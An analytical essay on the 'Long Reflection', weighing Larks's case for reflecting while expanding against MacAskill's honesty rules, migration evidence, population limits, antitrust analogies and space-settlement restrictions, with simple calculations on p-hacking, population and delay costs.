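Gloor thought that effective altruists had neglected another consideration, the "lack of morally urgent causes". Many dedicated altruists build their identity around a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. The abolitionists, for instance, formed their convictions while the slave trade was still going on. A Long Reflection would begin only after people had dealt with the worst problems, so its participants would be less likely to form such identities. Reflection might then feel less like a mission and more like writing the novel one had always meant to write. Gloor considered this neither good nor bad in itself, but it does mean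 that the participants would differ from people today in their motivation as well as in having more time.

Gloor's list of pitfalls gives Larks's worry about memes some support. An argument might persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and would feel as if they had been convinced of a sweet-centred morality. Others might find endless reflection so strange that they locked in some set of values on impulse to end it. Gloor thinks such failures are avoidable in theory but could be hard to avoid in practice.

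Larks would prefer physical progress even if moral progress turned out to be impossible, and suggests that competition and survival would limit arbitrary changes in values, "though perhaps not!" Assadi supports that doubt by arguing that competition can push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, because competition rewarded knowing how to feed more people even though it left them worse off.

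The same could happen to values. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves, with competition favouring those most devoted to their work. He also imagines settlers spreading through space without coordination. Those who used resources for anything except making more settlers would gradually lose out, until most of the universe belonged to agents whose main goal was to reproduce. He doesn't define such a future as bad and leaves open how good it might be. Preventing it would probably take a world government, very strong agreements between states, or technology that made defence much easier than attack. Hanson fears a world government at least as much as unplanned change.

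This is a direct problem for Larks's proposal to reflect and expand at the same time. If competition changed what the settlers valued, they could still decide later to stop competing and choose their future deliberately, but they would make that choice with their changed values.

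## Honesty rules, migration and reflection alongside expansion

To protect a society's thinking during the long reflection, MacAskill mainly proposes that people discourage deception and be fairly free to move to the societies they prefer. Larks doubts that these safeguards would make up for weaker competition.

### What a rule against lying would miss

MacAskill's rule covers lying, bullshitting and brainwashing. Larks replies that a lot depends on how complete MacAskill means this list to be, because the problems in universities are mostly subtler than lies. A researcher may drop a line of thought because colleagues would disapprove of its conclusions. Another may rerun an analysis until it gives the expected answer, which statisticians call p-hacking.

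P-hacking can mislead people without a single lie. Suppose a researcher tests 20 false hypotheses, and each test has a 5% chance of giving a positive result by luck. The chance of at least one positive result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The researcher can then publish only that result. Every number in the article would be correct, but readers would still come to believe something false.

Larks is right that MacAskill's list is too short, but it would be easy to lengthen. Many medical journals already refuse to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, which makes it harder to hide failed tests. Larks also mentions habits that effective altruists try to practise, such as interpreting opponents charitably, welcoming dissent and imagining beforehand how a plan might fail. Larks would expect standards at least this high from a humanity that spent centuries on philosophy. MacAskill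 could add these practices to the Long Reflection, but a society that kept expanding could adopt them too, because none of them requires a pause in growth.

They might not be enough in either case. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai describes human morality as in practice a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful philosophy. As evidence that people overrate their own judgement, he cites FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. It collapsed two months after Larks's post. One commenter thought FTX was a case of fraud and bad incentives instead. Either way, a community that admired the habits on Larks's list did not foresee the collapse. The market exposed the fraud when customers asked for their money back and the company couldn't pay, which gives Larks some support.

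MacAskill has since suggested measures that go beyond a ban on lying. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, he proposes an independent agency to rate AI models on how well they help people form correct beliefs. It could mark a model down for true but misleading statements. He also wants voting systems that let better arguments win. Researchers have known of better systems for decades, he writes, but institutions rarely adopt them because a new procedure changes who has power. Stronger honesty norms would face the same obstacle, since they would often require people who benefit from social pressure to give it up.

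### Migration as evidence

Larks agrees with MacAskill that migration is good evidence of revealed preference, meaning what people show they want through their choices rather than their words. Moving is expensive and disruptive, so people seldom do it just to make a point. The freedom to leave also restrains governments. Larks observes that empires found it harder to tyrannise people who could flee to the hills, and that communist regimes had to keep their citizens in at gunpoint.

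A decision to move shows only what somebody wanted beforehand. A commenter on Dai's post distinguishes wanting a thing from enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards, and argues that people's actions mostly reflect the wanting. Counting how many migrants later go home would help with this, but it would still leave out those who cannot move, such as farm animals and people not yet born. A society that kept slaves could also be very attractive to free settlers. MacAskill's claim is consistent with these examples, since he says only that migration is some evidence that a society is better for the migrants themselves.

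Larks's main objection is parasitism. A society might be pleasant to live in because it was good at begging or extorting resources from others. It might also depend on other societies to raise its people, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Societies A and B have a million people each. A has 10,000 more births than deaths a year, and 10,000 of its people move to B. B has 10,000 more deaths than births. Both populations stay at a million, and migration favours B every year. Yet if everyone lived as people in B do, the population would fall by 1% a year and would halve in

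ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 69 years

Ten billion people would dwindle to nobody in about 2,300 years, long before the end of a 10,000-year reflection.

However, not everyone could live as people in A do either, because the population would then grow by 1% a year, and ten billion people would become more than ten trillion in 700 years. Without new places to settle, a society needs births and deaths to balance on average, and A and B achieve this together. Whether B is a parasite depends on whether it pays its share. If it costs £200,000 to bring up a child, A spends £2 billion a year bringing up people who move to B, which B could repay. Migration figures alone can't show that a society would work if everyone copied it, so people would also need figures for births, deaths and payments between societies.

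### Population limits

Larks also thinks that MacAskill's suggested limit on a country's population, meant to prevent conquest, could stop the migration that his plan relies on. Larks finds it "not entirely implausible" that the United States, with allies such as Britain and Canada, could conquer the world today. If a Long Reflection began tomorrow, the United States might therefore have to stop all immigration, and perhaps deport people. Migration could then no longer show how attractive the country was. Larks adds that a limit could set off something like a bank run, with people rushing to get in before the country was full. Their moves would mainly reflect the expectation that the country would soon stop admitting people.

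MacAskill says only that his aim could "potentially" require such rules. A simple population limit would affect India and China before the United States, since each has about four times as many people. American power comes more from wealth and weapons, so Larks's example works only if the limit is on power and reducing population is one way to meet it. The Long Reflection would also begin only after existential security is achieved, and a world that one country could conquer at will might not qualify.

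A full country would still produce some evidence, because it could admit one person for each one who left and keep a waiting list. The American visa lottery for 2025 drew about 20 million entries for at most 55,000 visas, which suggests high demand. Entering a lottery is weaker evidence than moving, though, because it takes much less effort. A lottery would at least reduce the rush to get in, because arriving early would bring no advantage. People could also keep moving between smaller countries, but the evidence would be poorest for the most attractive society, where it would matter most.

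MacAskill's 2025 essay suggests a way around the problem. He still wants to stop any single country from dominating the world, but he proposes to do it by having several countries develop advanced AI together, or by giving America's allies a larger role in making computer chips. He expects a time when neither armies nor economies need human labour. A country's population would then matter much less to its power, so there would be little reason to limit immigration.

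### The antitrust analogy

MacAskill writes that population limits would work "just as" antitrust rules prevent one company from dominating a market. Larks correctly says that this gets the law wrong. Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it unlawful to "monopolize" any part of trade, but the US Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* says the Court long ago held that the section does not prohibit being a monopoly. According to the Department's *Competition and Monopoly*, a firm breaks the law if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained it, as distinct from growing through a superior product, business acumen or historic accident.

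European law is similar on this point. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) state that a company may become dominant on its own merits, particularly through its skills and abilities, but that once dominant, it has a special responsibility not to distort competition. Larks concludes that a faithful analogy would forbid countries from gaining people through slavery, but not through immigration or births.

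Merger control offers MacAskill a partial repair. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids one company to buy another if the purchase may greatly weaken competition or tend to create a monopoly, even if neither company has done anything wrong. In 1958 Pabst, America's tenth-largest brewer, bought Blatz, the eighteenth-largest. Together they sold less than 5% of the country's beer, but the US Supreme Court still found enough evidence of harm to competition to condemn the merger. Courts have since become more permissive, and Lande, Newman and Slaughter (2025) point out in *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law* that courts have almost entirely overlooked the clause about tending to create a monopoly. The European Union's merger regulation (2004) also provides for control of combinations that may "significantly impede effective competition".

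The equivalent for countries would be a rule against annexations and political unions that made one power dominant. This would cover Larks's example of America uniting with its allies, at least if they formed a single state, but it would not justify closing the border to individual migrants, who are more like customers choosing a better shop.

MacAskill could also give up the analogy and keep the limit. A government can fine or break up a company that dominates a market, but nobody could do this to a country that dominated the world. That is a reason to be stricter with countries than with companies, though it does not make a population limit a good way to do it.

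### Reflecting while settling space

Larks would have people reflect while they grow richer and settle other galaxies. Andrew Kao, who researches political economy and AI, has similarly suggested that interstellar travellers could hold the Long Reflection on board their ships, since their journeys might take thousands or even billions of years. Kao thinks they could restructure society as they saw fit, which might promote moral progress, but he also expects the ships to be short of resources. A small, isolated crew dividing up fixed supplies would live in much the kind of stagnant society that Larks fears. Crews on different ships would also find it hard to correct each other. A message from the Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to arrive.

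The main difficulty with Larks's proposal is that the first settlers might decide who controls distant resources for as long as those resources last. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill writes that almost all the resources people will ever use lie outside the solar system. He thinks it reasonably likely that these resources will in practice be divided by "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company gets there first keeps them indefinitely. This could waste almost all of the future's potential value. He also worries that within the solar system, one country could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent one without fighting anybody.

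Goldstein and Salib reply that first claims need not last, because owners trade. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and an owner who holds out for a better price gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. On this view, it usually works best to divide resources into medium-sized pieces with clear property rights, even if the first to arrive gets them. Common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, and dividing resources among everybody makes deals harder to make.

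MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse had suggested there might be nothing to trade. If two owners each want as many galaxies as possible, value every extra one equally and don't mind waiting, any swap that helps one will hurt the other. Goldstein and Salib answer that the owners could still specialise. One might work on faster ships and the other on better ways of using matter, and both would end up with more. Even patient owners would value faster ships, because the universe's expansion puts more galaxies out of reach every year.

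This is a good answer to the claim that trade would stop. It is less reassuring about who would be in control, because the first owner keeps its wealth when it trades. If a company claimed 1,000 galaxies and sold 600, the buyers would control those 600, but the company would own whatever they paid for them. It could also refuse to sell to anyone whose values it disliked. Oil has substitutes, but it is hard to think of one for matter and energy in general. Goldstein and Salib add that democracies can break up firms that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil, but Standard Oil was within reach of American courts, and a company that owned galaxies might not be.

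Their argument also assumes an answer to one of the questions the Long Reflection is supposed to settle. When economists prove that markets are efficient, they measure welfare by how far people satisfy their preferences. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of something else, such as pleasure, art or friendship. MacAskill draws a similar comparison between satisfying preferences and maximising good experiences. If the hedonists are right, markets could allocate galaxies efficiently for billions of years and still produce very little of value.

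Goldstein and Salib give a reason to expect moral progress in a competitive society that resembles Larks's. Someone could avoid unwelcome moral truths by retreating to the desert, but might die there and leave no followers. Anyone who preaches risks hearing a better argument. So if open discussion favours the truth, avoiding it is risky. Interstellar settlement would make avoidance much safer, since a group with plenty of energy could live comfortably in its own galaxy without listening to anyone else.

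### What it would cost to wait

Humanity could delay settlement for a long time without losing much. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that a reflection would ideally last thousands of years. He had calculated that it could last at most millions of years before humanity started "losing appreciable fractions of the future".

A rough calculation shows why the bound is so high. A traveller leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by roughly one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of distance, the share of the reachable universe that a year's delay costs is about

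3 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

Waiting 10,000 years would lose about 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a million years about 0.02%. If the delay helped people use the rest even slightly better, it would be worth the loss. But Larks argues that the delay would make people worse at thinking, not that it would lose too many galaxies. If Larks is right, people might use the galaxies less well after 10,000 years than if they had set off at once.

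Waiting would also work only if nearly everyone did it, because a single group that left early could claim what the others had left. MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay the large-scale acquisition of space resources, but he still recommends trying. A treaty could require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the solar system or claimed anything there, with an exception for scientific missions. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he proposes promoting an interpretation of the existing Outer Space Treaty that would make such grabs clearly illegal.

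Some of these restrictions would slow growth more than a ban on interstellar travel. MacAskill's 2025 essay also considers temporary limits on using resources elsewhere in the solar system. He estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources would lower the ceiling on industrial expansion by a factor of about a billion, to roughly what the sunlight reaching Earth could support. If energy use grew by 2% a year, people would reach this lower ceiling about a thousand years before they would have reached the higher one. Larks could cite this as evidence that the restrictions would eventually limit growth.

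MacAskill would like major new laws to expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. This would partly answer Hanson's fear that a small group could veto the end of a Long Reflection, because supporters would have to win a new vote each time. But it would make a long delay fragile, because one lapse might be enough for somebody to launch. A 10,000-year ban would need about 500 renewals, and if each had a 99% chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be about 0.7%. For a 300-year ban, which would need 15 renewals, the chance would be 86%.

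### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the Long Reflection as one proposal for what viatopia would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People could aim for it without knowing what the best future was, just as a teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education. He is thinking of the transition to superintelligence, whereas Ord imagined the reflection taking place before anyone built a superintelligent system.

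MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia should have includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability and the ability to gain from trade. Larks would welcome all of these, but their inclusion is not a concession to him. The essay does not discuss his argument, and MacAskill had already assumed great technological power when he described the Long Reflection in 2018. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) had also called the reflection one possible version of viatopia. Abundance is a level of wealth, so a society could keep it for centuries without growing. The list also includes the ability to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off, whereas Larks credits war with rewarding groups that understood the world.

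In a note, MacAskill sets the threshold for viatopia at an expected value of at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib object to this definition. They imagine a small group seizing power with a 20% chance of reaching 50% of the best possible value, and nothing otherwise, while liberal institutions would be certain to reach 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of passing the threshold. Larks's proposal could also fail this test and still be the best choice available.

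Larks's plan would probably do well on MacAskill's conditions of abundance and technology, but it would do less well on his condition that a wide variety of futures remain possible, because each permanent claim to a galaxy would rule some out. MacAskill's suggested exception for scientific missions would let people build starships and explore without making such claims. It would not allow the settlement Larks wants, but it would preserve some of the practical challenges he thinks keep people honest.
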